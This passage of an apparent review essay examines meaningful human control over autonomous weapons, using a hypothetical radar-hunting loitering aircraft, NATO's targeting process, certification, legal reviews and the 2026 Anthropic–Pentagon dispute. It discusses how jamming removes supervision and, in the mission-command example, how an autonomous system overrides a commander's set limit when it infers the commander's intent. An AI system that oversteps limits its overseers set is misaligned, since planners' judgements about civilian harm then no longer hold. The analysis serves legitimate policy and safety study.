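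Intervention after failure also does little for this weapon, because each aircraft destroys itself in its first attack. The supervisor can protect a wrongly chosen radar only by vetoing the attack. After a mistake, the supervisor can hold back aircraft still on the ground and, if there is a communications link, recall those in the air. Scharre warns that users of the Israeli Harpy, a real weapon of this type that can search for more than two and a half hours, may not be able to recall any already in the air.

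Jamming cuts the link, so the supervisor can no longer see what the aircraft is doing or stop it, even if it has plenty of fuel and dives slowly enough to be interrupted. If the aircraft continues to attack, the human is out of the loop, whatever its makers call it. The US Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, and its definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to end engagements even when the weapon fails. A radar-hunting weapon designed to keep attacking without a link therefore doesn't fit that definition.

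This is a practical problem because the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, according to another article in War on the Rocks. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian loitering weapon that Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025. It can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly select and attack targets by itself.

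Designers can preserve human control by making the aircraft break off when it loses its link, then fly home or disarm itself. The ICRC proposes that new treaty rules require effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralisation. With this design, however, an enemy who can jam the link can defeat the weapon without shooting it down. A commander might accept that risk near a city but not over an empty desert.

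The commander could also let the aircraft go on without a link to attack a site that staff had just examined, which Article 36's interpretation of "an attack" allows. Human control over that strike would come from the examination and the limits in the aircraft's orders, not from supervision.

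## Control through planning: the military targeting process

When the radar hunter attacks without a link, human control over the strike comes from decisions people made before launch. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that Western militaries control force throughout such planning, whatever weapon they use. People set goals, study targets, estimate civilian harm and impose restrictions long before anyone fires. Ekelhof therefore wants the debate to start from the targeting process rather than from the weapon, its critical functions or the individual attack.

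The article draws on documents and fieldwork. Ekelhof interviewed or spoke informally with more than fifty practitioners, including commanders, planners, intelligence officers, legal advisers, operators and the "targeteers" who prepare targets. She also took part in targeting courses, conferences and wargames and observed exercises, because NATO's written doctrine leaves much to the judgement of the people who apply it. Few civilians get this kind of access. But the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned the research, the defence ministry cleared it for release, and the interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what they said. The account covers only NATO and its members, and other armed forces may choose targets quite differently.

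### NATO's six phases

The process starts with a political decision. The North Atlantic Council, in which all NATO members sit, decides to intervene, sets the goals and limits of the campaign, and approves broad sets of targets such as ground forces or air defences. It passes these to a joint force commander, who runs the campaign and needs the council's approval for any target outside those sets. Six phases follow. Ekelhof used an edition of the doctrine that NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has since replaced. Roorda (2015) goes through an older edition in *NATO's Targeting Process* to show where the law applies.

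1. The joint force commander turns the council's goals into military objectives and, together with the commanders of the land, air, naval and special forces, into concrete tasks. Staff consider violent action for the first time here. They may plan to destroy or neutralise only military targets.
2. Intelligence staff and targeteers work out which particular targets would serve those objectives. The joint force commander decides which of them go on a prioritised list.
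3. Specialists match each target with a means of affecting it, which need not be lethal. They recommend the type and number of weapons and estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander uses that estimate to judge proportionality.
4. The joint force commander gives final approval to the targets and the means, and assigns each target to one of the forces along with any restrictions. Commanders who doubt that a unit can comply with the law can impose stricter limits on it.
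5. The assigned unit repeats these steps in more detail, looking at matters such as civilians' daily movements, the time of day and the direction of attack. Its commander approves the mission and its crews carry it out.
6. Analysts assess whether the attack had the intended effect and whether it was lawful. Their findings feed back into the first phase.

The phases overlap in practice, and staff often return to earlier ones.

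Suppose a campaign needs safe airspace over one province. The council has approved air defences as a target set, and the joint force commander makes the province's radars an objective. Targeteers identify which radars matter most. Specialists compare the loitering aircraft with a cruise missile and with jamming, and the commander assigns the job to an air unit, forbidding attacks within two kilometres of a town. The unit then sets the search area and the six-hour limit. The aircraft starts searching for radar signals only after these steps. The debate about critical functions mostly concerns those six hours, which are part of the fifth phase.

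### How a target gets onto the list

Ekelhof examines the second phase most closely, because most of what soldiers mean by selecting a target happens there. It has five parts.

In target analysis, staff study an enemy system as a whole to find the points where an attack would have the effect the commander wants. An air-defence network includes radars, launchers, command posts and the links between them, and one radar may matter only because three launchers depend on it. Ekelhof uses the example of an oil refinery to show the harm a mistake at this stage can do. A bomb on the wrong spot could start a fire that endangers the population and permanently ruins the plant. Planners might do better to disable it by non-lethal means, but they would need experts in both refineries and non-lethal methods, and NATO has few experts in non-lethal methods.

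This analysis can take many months, so staff should ideally begin in peacetime. Governments are reluctant to allow this because preparing a list of targets in a country they are not in conflict with is politically sensitive. According to Ekelhof, NATO members overestimated how many targets they could prepare in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. A force can then run out of prepared targets within days or weeks.

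During vetting, staff check the intelligence behind each target to confirm that the object does what analysts think it does. They have to keep checking. Fighters may turn a hospital into a command centre and leave a week later, and local people may then start using the building again.

During validation, staff assess whether the military should attack the target. They consider whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, how many civilians it might harm, whether the site is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if they left it alone. They also check the plan against other operations to avoid, for example, bombing a building that friendly troops are about to enter.

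During nomination, the land, air, naval and special forces propose validated targets for a joint target list. The list contains every known target within the council's approved sets that the military is considering. Being on the list does not mean a target has been approved for attack.

During prioritisation, a working group of staff from different commands reviews the targets several times, then presents them to a board that includes legal and political advisers, national representatives and the commander. The commander approves, rejects or suspends each target, for instance suspending it because the intelligence is insufficient. The approved targets make up the joint prioritised target list.

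By this point people have selected the radar several times. The council chose air defences as a category, analysts identified this radar as one that mattered, one of the forces nominated it, and the commander approved it. Specialists have not yet worked out which weapon would suit it. When people say that an autonomous weapon "selects" a target, they usually mean only that its sensors register an object that fits a description, which Ekelhof calls target recognition. She concludes that target selection, supposedly a critical function of the weapon, is mainly done by staff without any weapon.

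The steps do not strictly follow this order. In Ekelhof's account, the prioritised list already proposes lethal or non-lethal means, and Roorda notes that scarce weapons often lead militaries to choose targets that suit what they have. Whether people select the target also depends on what the list contains. They have done so if an entry identifies one radar at known coordinates. But if the entry is only "radars of this type in this province", they have selected a category, and the match made by the aircraft's software determines which radar it destroys.

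### The pilot who does not see the target

If control lies in planning, the person who releases an ordinary weapon may have surprisingly little of it. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to destroy a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Ekelhof based the case largely on interviews, to illustrate a routine mission.

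Before the flight, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to hit, the recommended weapons, the weather forecast and an estimate of civilian harm. The estimated harm is low as long as the pilot takes the precautions the planners prescribed.

The pilot then goes through the standard steps of an attack, which are to find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find the compound, the pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach it. Fixing a target normally means confirming its identity with the aircraft's sensors, but in this weather the pilot relies on the coordinates and on the staff who validated the target. Tracking takes no effort because a compound doesn't move. For the targeting step, intelligence officers, lawyers and the commander have already considered the law, civilian harm and the risk to friendly forces, so the pilot only loads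 the coordinates and the angle, course and speed of impact. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may often strike without asking for approval in flight.

When the aircraft comes within range, its computer indicates the best moment to release the bombs and the pilot presses the switch. The bombs steer themselves to the coordinates by satellite. Afterwards the pilot may be able to report little more than a hit, so others have to gather more information about the damage. The pilot never sees the target, collects intelligence about it or makes a legal assessment.

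The pilot's role resembles Article 36's example of a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, so one could conclude that the pilot lacks meaningful control. One could also say that the pilot has it, because the pilot expects a known weapon to have a known effect on a known target and has reason to trust the people who approved it. Ekelhof thinks that whether the pilot has control may be the wrong question. She asks whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions, and calls the arrangement "distributed control", in which many people decide different things at different stages and no single decision settles everything.

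Ekelhof cites some evidence that reducing civilian casualties depends on the entire engagement process, including planning and training, and not just on a drone's features. It comes from the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation that studied operational data on US drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Those drones had human pilots, so the finding doesn't show that good planning can make up for not having one.

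The F-16 case is a serious problem for the view that the person releasing a weapon must personally understand the target and its surroundings. Either that requirement is too strict, or militaries have been using ordinary bombs without meaningful control for decades. The case is a much weaker objection to Article 36's 2013 requirements, which refer to adequate information for operators and planners, because the planners of this mission knew a great deal about the compound.

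The case also doesn't show that planning can control a weapon that finds its own targets, because a human chose this particular compound. Replacing the F-16 with an uncrewed aircraft that carried the same bombs to the same coordinates would change little, since the pilot wasn't judging the target anyway. But if the uncrewed aircraft had orders to bomb any compound in the district that matched a description, nobody would have vetted the compound it hit or estimated the civilian harm there.

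### The Dutch "wider loop"

The Dutch government's advisory council on foreign affairs (AIV) and advisory committee on public international law (CAVV) had already applied this thinking to autonomous weapons. Their 2015 joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes two loops. In the narrow loop, the weapon selects and attacks a particular target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose targets and weapons, consider the consequences for civilians and decide whether to deploy.

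The Dutch bodies define an autonomous weapon more narrowly than most, as one whose attack no human can stop after launch. Humans are by definition outside such a weapon's narrow loop, but the Dutch bodies argue that humans still play a decisive part in the wider loop. Humans set the type of target, the area and the duration, and the weapon applies those rules to what its sensors detect. The Dutch bodies therefore explicitly prefer to judge human control over the entire process, whereas Article 36 judges it over individual attacks. Critics find this too permissive, because almost any deliberately launched weapon has humans in its wider loop.

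The report attaches conditions. The real decision to use force is made earlier, when the weapon is deployed, so the commander must know more than the user of an ordinary weapon, including how likely the sensors are to misread a signal and whether the programmed description leaves room for false targets. Control is stronger when the weapon has a narrow task, stays in one place, operates briefly and works in surroundings that change little. Control is lost if the weapon can learn and rewrite its own rules until nobody can predict its behaviour. The radar hunter with a fixed signal library would do well by these criteria over an empty desert for an hour, but much worse over a province full of towns for six hours, even if the humans in its wider loop were the same.

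Ekelhof attended the committee's meetings as an observer, and Roorda thanks her and committee member Terry Gill for comments on his chapter. The agreement among the committee, Ekelhof and Roorda is therefore weaker support for the process view than agreement among three independent studies would be.

The two bodies updated their advice for a treaty conference at the end of 2021, and the English version, also called *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, appeared in April 2022. They dropped the loop vocabulary because it had not helped international efforts to agree on concepts and rules. They kept the 2015 definition and still focused on the whole process, which now included design and procurement. They state that no single person should hold all the responsibility for meaningful human control, and that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process humans must exercise control.

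The update's main change is to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and further regulation of "semi-autonomous" ones. It is hard to tell which category the Israeli Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon, belongs to. The 2015 report used it as the example of a weapon with humans out of the loop, but the update lists it as semi-autonomous and therefore potentially lawful. However, the update also adopts Amoroso and Tamburrini's version of Sharkey's five-level scale and calls weapons at the most autonomous level incompatible with the law of war. The Harpy, as the 2015 report describes it, seems to belong at that level.

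### Roorda and the point of no return

Roorda offers the most careful legal argument for control through planning. Roorda argues that no rule requires the weapon itself to be able to tell soldiers from civilians and weigh civilian harm against military advantage, although many critics of autonomous weapons assume that it must. The law requires that the effects of an attack be lawful, whether people achieve this through the weapon's abilities or through the way they use it. A weapon that distinguishes poorly can therefore be lawful in a place where it will encounter no civilians or civilian objects.

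Somebody must still decide that the effects will be lawful, and Roorda places that decision at the point after which humans can no longer influence those effects. For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that its users can reprogram in flight, it is the last moment when they can do so. For an aircraft programmed to find and destroy tanks in a certain area, it is the launch, perhaps hours before the aircraft fires. Every weapon has such a point, so in Roorda's view there is always a central human decision, and no weapon is truly autonomous.

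The person who makes the decision needs to know five things:

- the situation at that moment
- how the weapon will function and what effects it will have
- how the situation might change before those effects occur
- how accurate the intelligence is
- what the law and the military's own orders require.

If the person deciding on the attack isn't convinced that it will stay within the law, they must postpone it, cancel it or reduce the uncertainty. Planners can reduce the uncertainty by naming more specific targets, excluding target types that resemble civilian objects, shrinking the area, shortening the mission, gathering more intelligence, warning civilians or choosing another weapon. Roorda concludes that militaries may lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they follow steps like NATO's and humans keep making these decisions, though he doesn't claim that the process guarantees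 lawful conduct.

He also points out that a commander may understand a more sophisticated weapon less well and so restrict it more, even though it might be able to cope with more complex surroundings. On this view, a simple radar-hunting weapon with a short list of signals could end up with more freedom than one that uses machine learning.

The argument refutes the claim that a weapon is unlawful merely because it can't assess proportionality. An artillery shell can't do so either. The argument is less convincing about the role of NATO's procedure, because Roorda himself distinguishes targets that staff have fully developed, such as a certain vehicle at a certain place, from targets known only as members of an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When a crew comes across a target of the second kind, someone must collect more information about it, and an officer with the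 authority to approve attacks must agree before the crew strikes. An autonomous weapon that searches for a type of target skips both steps. The military can then follow NATO's procedure only up to the launch, and the restrictions on area, time and target type have to substitute for the missing approval.

### Commanding the machine

A more recent proposal would loosen those restrictions. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, suggested that commanders could write "advance control directives" before deploying an autonomous weapon. These are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. A weapon's directive would set out well-bounded actions that it may take in a range of situations, so that responsible people make these decisions beforehand and nobody has to intervene constantly.

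In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating machines as subordinates under mission command, a philosophy that many Western armies profess. Commanders explain what they want to achieve and why, set limits, and let subordinates work out how. Hepworth and colleagues use "meaningful human control" to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They argue that this wastes much of the benefit of autonomy and fails when an enemy cuts the communications link. Under meaningful human command, the machine acts on its own within the commander's intent.

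Their worked example is a fictional rescue. A commander instructs an uncrewed ground vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital, to put concealment before speed, and to report any detour that would lengthen the journey by more than 5 per cent. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. When its request for guidance doesn't get through, the vehicle takes the detour because the commander's overall aim was to save the soldier. The commander approves when the link returns, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

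The vehicle acted sensibly, but it broke a limit that a human had set, and both the wider loop and Roorda's argument rely on a weapon staying within its limits. Unlike a detour, an attack can't be undone when a commander learns of it afterwards. Suppose the radar hunter follows a strong signal three kilometres outside its search area because its software infers that the commander's aim is to clear the airspace. If planners drew the boundary there to keep the aircraft away from a town, their judgement about civilian harm no longer applies to the strike.

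Hepworth and colleagues accept that the analogy with human subordinates is imperfect, because the mutual trust on which mission command depends doesn't carry over to machines. They don't expect commanders to predict everything such a machine will do, and want designers and military users to shape its choices through constraints, testing and joint training. The Dutch bodies, by contrast, held in 2015 that meaningful human control ends when people can no longer predict a weapon's behaviour. The stricter Dutch view seems safer for attacks, at least until someone shows how a weapon could recognise which of its limits it may relax.

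### Self-defence and fleeting targets

NATO's process is most thorough when planners have weeks and the target is a building. A crew defending itself against a missile attack has no time to convene a board, so Ekelhof leaves defensive systems such as Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome out of her analysis. She mentions aircraft that release decoys automatically as soon as they detect jamming, once the crew has flicked a "consent" switch at the start of the mission.

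Leaving out defensive weapons is a big omission, since they make up most of the autonomous weapons in use today. Crews plan how to use them, but nobody develops, vets and approves each incoming missile as a target. The remaining control comes from the weapon's settings and the supervisor. Roorda adds that ground troops responding to an enemy attack don't need approval for each attack they make either, so a good deal of ordinary fighting also happens outside the full process.

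The other difficulty is that some targets appear too late for the full cycle, and others are known to staff but not yet located. NATO handles these through dynamic targeting, which compresses largely the same steps as deliberate targeting. A pilot on such a mission may take off knowing only where and when to patrol. The pilot then receives instructions by radio, with only the information needed to hit the target. According to the ICRC post, the pilot may not even know what kind of target it is or why the military wants to strike it.

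Ekelhof maintains that control is still distributed in dynamic targeting, because the strategy, the law and the rules of engagement still apply, and because dynamic targeting, like deliberate targeting, needs a lot of preparation. That is true, but people have much less time to check one another's work. A typical dynamic target is a mobile radar that transmits for a few minutes and then drives away. A radar-hunting weapon that can circle for hours is most useful against this kind of target. The share of such targets would probably grow in a large war, since NATO has struggled to prepare enough targets even for much smaller campaigns.

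### Automation within the process

Locating control in the targeting process doesn't protect it from automation. Ekelhof reports a Pentagon intelligence specialist's estimate that 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is intelligence work, and this is where militaries were introducing software first. Analysts needed the help, since at the time of her article they could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the video that military drones collected, and watching a single feed took at least three people.

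Ekelhof thinks such software could strengthen human control by giving people a better understanding of the battlefield, but she concedes that it could also cause an unacceptable loss of control. What people and machines do at one step of the process limits the choices at the next. If a program selects the footage analysts see and labels a lorry in it as a weapon carrier, that label may pass through vetting and validation and reach the commander as an established fact. The commander still approves the target, but experiments would have to test how far commanders question what software gives them. The programmers who chose the labels also influenced the decision, perhaps years earlier and without knowing about the campaign.

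Distributing control across many people gives them several chances to catch such a mistake, but it also lets each of them assume that somebody else has checked. Ekelhof acknowledges that the process produces errors even without new technology, because it is complex and involves people from different countries, services and professions. In 2018 she thought no state had yet dealt with these problems comprehensively. She also warned that in a major war governments might abandon their self-imposed limits and rely more on autonomous systems if they believed their opponents were willing to take greater risks.

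## Control through design: engineers, programmers and testers

The limits that planners put into an aircraft's orders work only if the aircraft keeps to them and recognises the right targets. That depends largely on engineers, programmers and testers, who may never see the battlefield, so many writers count them among those who control targeting.

For the radar-hunting aircraft, designers first decide which radar types to include in the library of signals and what to do about a military radar whose signal closely resembles a civilian one. If the software learns from examples instead of using a fixed library, people choose the examples and label each one as military or civilian. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but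 it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A radar classifier could fail in the same way if all its military examples were recorded in one desert, and testers would not notice the problem if they used more recordings from that desert.

Engineers also determine which limits a commander can set. A commander can't forbid attacks near a town if the aircraft can't store a boundary. The designers decide what the aircraft does if it crosses a boundary or malfunctions. Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, self-destructing and returning to a set area as options.

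### The threshold

Recognition software typically scores how well a signal matches a radar's, and somebody has to choose the score at which the aircraft attacks. With a lower threshold, the software finds more radars but also mistakes more civilian transmitters for radars.

In an illustrative case, an area holds 5 military radars and 100 civilian transmitters, and the commander has enough aircraft to attack everything the software identifies as a radar. With a loose threshold, the software detects 95 per cent of the radars and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian transmitters for radars. On average, that means 4.75 correct attacks and 2 wrong ones, so about 30 per cent of the attacks are wrong. With a strict threshold, it detects 80 per cent of the radars and misidentifies 0.2 per cent of the transmitters. That means an average of 4 correct attacks and 0.2 wrong ones, so about 5 per cent are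 wrong.

The engineer who chooses between these settings changes what the aircraft attacks. On the loose setting, it destroys an average of 0.75 more radars and 1.8 more civilian transmitters than on the strict one. A commander might well reject that trade-off, but won't be consulted if the threshold is fixed at the factory.

The engineer doesn't determine the result alone, however, because the share of wrong attacks also depends on where the commander sends the aircraft:

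| Civilian transmitters in the area | Wrong attacks, loose threshold | Wrong attacks, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 30% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 33% |

The loose setting does about as well in the emptiest area as the strict setting does in the middle area. The engineer knows the error rates but not the area. The commander may know the area, but can't work out any of these figures after hearing only that the software "detects 95 per cent of radars". It would help to let the commander set the threshold for each mission, with an estimate of how many wrong attacks to expect.

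### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed a theory of what makes human control meaningful, which they intended engineers to use as design requirements. They start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action only if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him going outside to help somebody fails the first condition, even if he sees that he ought to help. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt both conditions to actions that people carry out through machines.

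They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software lie between the human and the effect. The test comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Similarly, a weapon that hits the right target meets the condition only if it would have held back from a wrong one. The system must be one that would have registered a difference in the relevant facts and would have behaved differently if the humans' reasons had changed. These humans may be designers or legislators as well as commanders. The theory doesn't require perfection, and users have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

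The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The term comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be incapable of responsible action at the time of a crash but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

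The same person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Programmers might know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The weapon would then be outside meaningful human control, even though everyone had acted in good faith.

To apply tracking to the radar hunter, suppose its commander wants to destroy military radars and spare civilians. If the transmitter belonged to a weather station, the aircraft would almost never attack it, at least with the strict threshold. If the transmitter were a military radar next to a block of flats, the aircraft would dive just as it would in open country, because the signal is the same. It therefore tracks the commander's reason for sparing weather stations but not the reason for sparing the flats. Planners can make up for this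 by choosing an area without flats. The theory allows for such measures, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that separate lanes could keep a self-driving car under control even if it can't deal safely with cyclists.

The tracing condition is not met if only the engineer knows the error rates and only the commander expects to be held responsible for the mission. Giving the commander the figures in the table, and enough training to use them, would do much to meet it.

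Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an attack from a distance and well in advance. But they think Roorda assumes too quickly that existing targeting procedures are enough, because a procedure can require commanders to assess complicated software without giving them the ability to do it. In their view, the robots of 2018 would not have been under meaningful human control if they had attacked unsupervised in unstructured surroundings, though later robots might be.

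### Objections and refinements

One objection is that the theory counts some terrible attacks as well controlled. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, because control is what makes the commander culpable. But it is then unclear whether the "relevant" reasons are those the commander has or those the commander ought to have, and a weapon could track the first without tracking the second. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds the current formulations ambiguous and tries to make the idea easier to apply.

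The tracing condition is also easy to meet if read literally. A junior tester who understood the weapon and felt responsible for it would satisfy the condition, even with no power to keep the weapon out of use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people in the chain who can prevent bad outcomes, so they could reasonably add authority to the definition.

*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) combines the theory with Ekelhof's account of targeting. It distinguishes an operational level, where planners constrain the weapon, from a design level, where engineers make the weapon respond to the planners' reasons. Planners who don't understand the design are using an opaque weapon, and engineers who don't know how the military plans its missions can't build in the right constraints. Umbrello therefore wants the people who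 plan operations to join the design teams. A kill switch isn't enough, because the commander may see what the weapon is doing without understanding why.

Umbrello argues that even "full" autonomy is unproblematic if both levels meet strict conditions. He admits that the argument is weaker for weapons that have to adapt to changing situations, especially on the ground, and is more comfortable with aircraft. But he models air missions on the one flown by Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, whose target other people had chosen. The radar hunter finds its own targets, so it is one of the difficult cases.

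Verdiesen's oversight framework adds time. It is a grid whose rows are the technology, the people working with it, and the institutions that govern both, and whose columns are the periods before, during and after the weapon's deployment. For the Dutch armed forces, the grid includes a political mandate before a mission, rules of engagement during it and an after-action report at the end. In this framework, autonomy appears to mainly disrupt the middle of the grid, where people work with the weapon during deployment. The radar hunter without a link is an extreme example, since nobody works with it once it is in the air. The grid helps identify such gaps, but it can't show whether strong control in one box makes up for missing control in another.

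### Certifying the weapon

None of these theories explains how to show that a particular weapon is good enough. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives that question priority in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), published in Technology and Society. She argues that governments should demand "meaningful human certification" of weapons instead of meaningful human control at the moment of use.

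Cummings first argues that people decide badly under pressure. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident. Humans were in the loop throughout, but they had little time, and a controller who knew about the helicopters had not told the controller speaking to the pilots. She thinks it is wrong to call decisions under such conditions meaningful control.

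Cummings proposes certification at two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior human certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, testing has to show that the weapon can identify and engage that target with better odds than a human, and that it is secure against hacking. The Tomahawk cruise missile meets the design-layer requirement for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets, but these are only a small share of all targets. If a weapon ever proved better than humans against moving targets too, she thinks militaries would be obliged to use it.

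Cummings was pessimistic about that in 2019 because image-recognition software made mistakes when, for instance, a school bus lay on its side. AI has improved a great deal since then. She also admits that engineers do not know how to test learning systems for possible errors or predict when one will misidentify something. This problem is harder to dismiss, because it means her proposal depends on a test that did not exist when she made it.

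Such a test would be demanding even in the simple radar example. To be 95 per cent confident that the software misidentifies no more than 0.2 per cent of civilian transmitters, testers would need about 1,500 independent trials without a single error. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions in which the military uses the aircraft, and those could change within a week if an enemy altered how its radars transmit.

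Certification also does not stop people from choosing the wrong target. Cummings describes the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when an American satellite-guided bomb accurately hit coordinates that the CIA had got wrong, killing three journalists. Cummings argues that at this layer it is at least clear who made the decision. That helps investigators but does not prevent the attack.

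### Legal reviews of new weapons

Before a new weapon enters service, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the state developing or acquiring it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues argue that reviewers of an autonomous weapon also make a first determination of the kind and degree of human control that its lawful use would require. Reviewers might find, for instance, that the radar hunter is lawful only where planners can rule out civilian transmitters of a similar type.

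Reviewers can do more if they start early. If they conclude at the end that a supervisor must be able to intervene, engineers may have to redesign the whole interface. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want lawyers to help turn legal requirements into engineering decisions during development. They also recommend trials with the people who will use the weapon, because designers may have assumed that operators are more attentive and understand more than they do.

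Software makes these reviews harder to rely on. Switching from the strict threshold to the loose one would take moments and leave the aircraft looking the same, but in the illustrative area it would multiply the expected number of wrong attacks by ten. Reviewers would learn very little about the later version from a review of the earlier one, so they need to know about such changes and review the important ones.

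In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would put more of this into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the department would collect reports of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's budget request that year proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

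### What design can't replace

In a 2020 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, Boulanin and colleagues divided control measures into restrictions on the weapon, restrictions on its surroundings, and supervision. Restrictions on the weapon include fail-safes and limits on the size of its effects. A military can restrict the surroundings by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or by putting up barriers and warning signs on land. Supervision depends on a suitable interface and on training.

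Boulanin and colleagues want all three classes of control in most foreseeable situations, but a strong measure in one class can partly make up for a weak one in another. If the enemy may jam the link, the weapon needs a narrower target profile and better fail-safes. Live supervision may be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances when the targets are objects, provided the other two classes give the user enough certainty that no protected people or objects are at risk. Boulanin and colleagues think live supervision is probably always necessary when the targets are people. A soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and no target profile written beforehand can reliably allow for that.

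Boulanin and colleagues give no formula for deciding how much control a mission needs. An exercise with fictional missions at their 2019 workshop suggested that no single combination of controls would suit every case.

They also say that human involvement at earlier stages, such as design, can't substitute for measures at the point of use that let people judge a specific attack. Their position is closer to Article 36's than to Cummings's.

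Later work has mostly built on the three classes. The ICRC (2022) recommended that autonomous weapons that states don't prohibit be used only against objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It also recommended limits on duration, area and scale, partly so that humans can judge the particular attack. Ioana Puscas, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that the three classes are now widely regarded as practical limits on autonomous weapons, although what control means is still disputed.

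### Control or only causation?

A programmer who sets a threshold in a weapon's software may help cause an attack five years later on a radar that didn't exist when the programmer set it. Many people help cause an attack without controlling it. The maker of a faulty map of Belgrade contributed to the bombing of the Chinese embassy there in 1999, but it would be odd to say that the mapmaker controlled the bombing.

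*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Control also has levels, so a person can be in control at one level and not at another.

By this definition, the programmer has no control over the particular attack. Once the military has the aircraft, the programmer doesn't know about the mission, can't see the radar and can't stop the dive. But the programmer does have a more general goal, that aircraft of this type attack certain signals and ignore others, and testing shows how reliably they do so. The mapmaker had no such goal, since the map was not meant to cause a bombing. A programmer who deliberately trades off missed radars against wrong attacks is setting a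 policy for all later attacks, much as a legislator who sets a speed limit influences all drivers without controlling any one of them.

That general control can also include a loop, though a slow one. If units report wrong attacks to the manufacturer, and engineers use the reports to change the software, the engineers are sensing, deciding and intervening over months. The Senate committee's proposal to collect records of failures would support this loop. Without such reports, designers have to guess how their weapon behaves in war.

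Designers seem to have control over a weapon's general behaviour, but not over an individual attack. Their decisions become part of the commander's control over an attack only when the commander knows about them and takes them into account. Whether designers should also be legally liable for the results is a separate question.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Designers usually hand over a weapon and let the military decide how to use it, but in 2026 a supplier tried to keep some control over how its product was used. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had agreed to supply it for a Pentagon platform, barring only its use for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered suppliers in January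 to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a national security supply chain risk under two laws.

Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous ones. This is the kind of argument a designer can make, since the people who train a model are among those who know most about how it fails. The theory of tracing implies that they shouldn't assume their responsibility ends at delivery.

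The Pentagon's side held that elected and military leaders must decide how the armed forces fight. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

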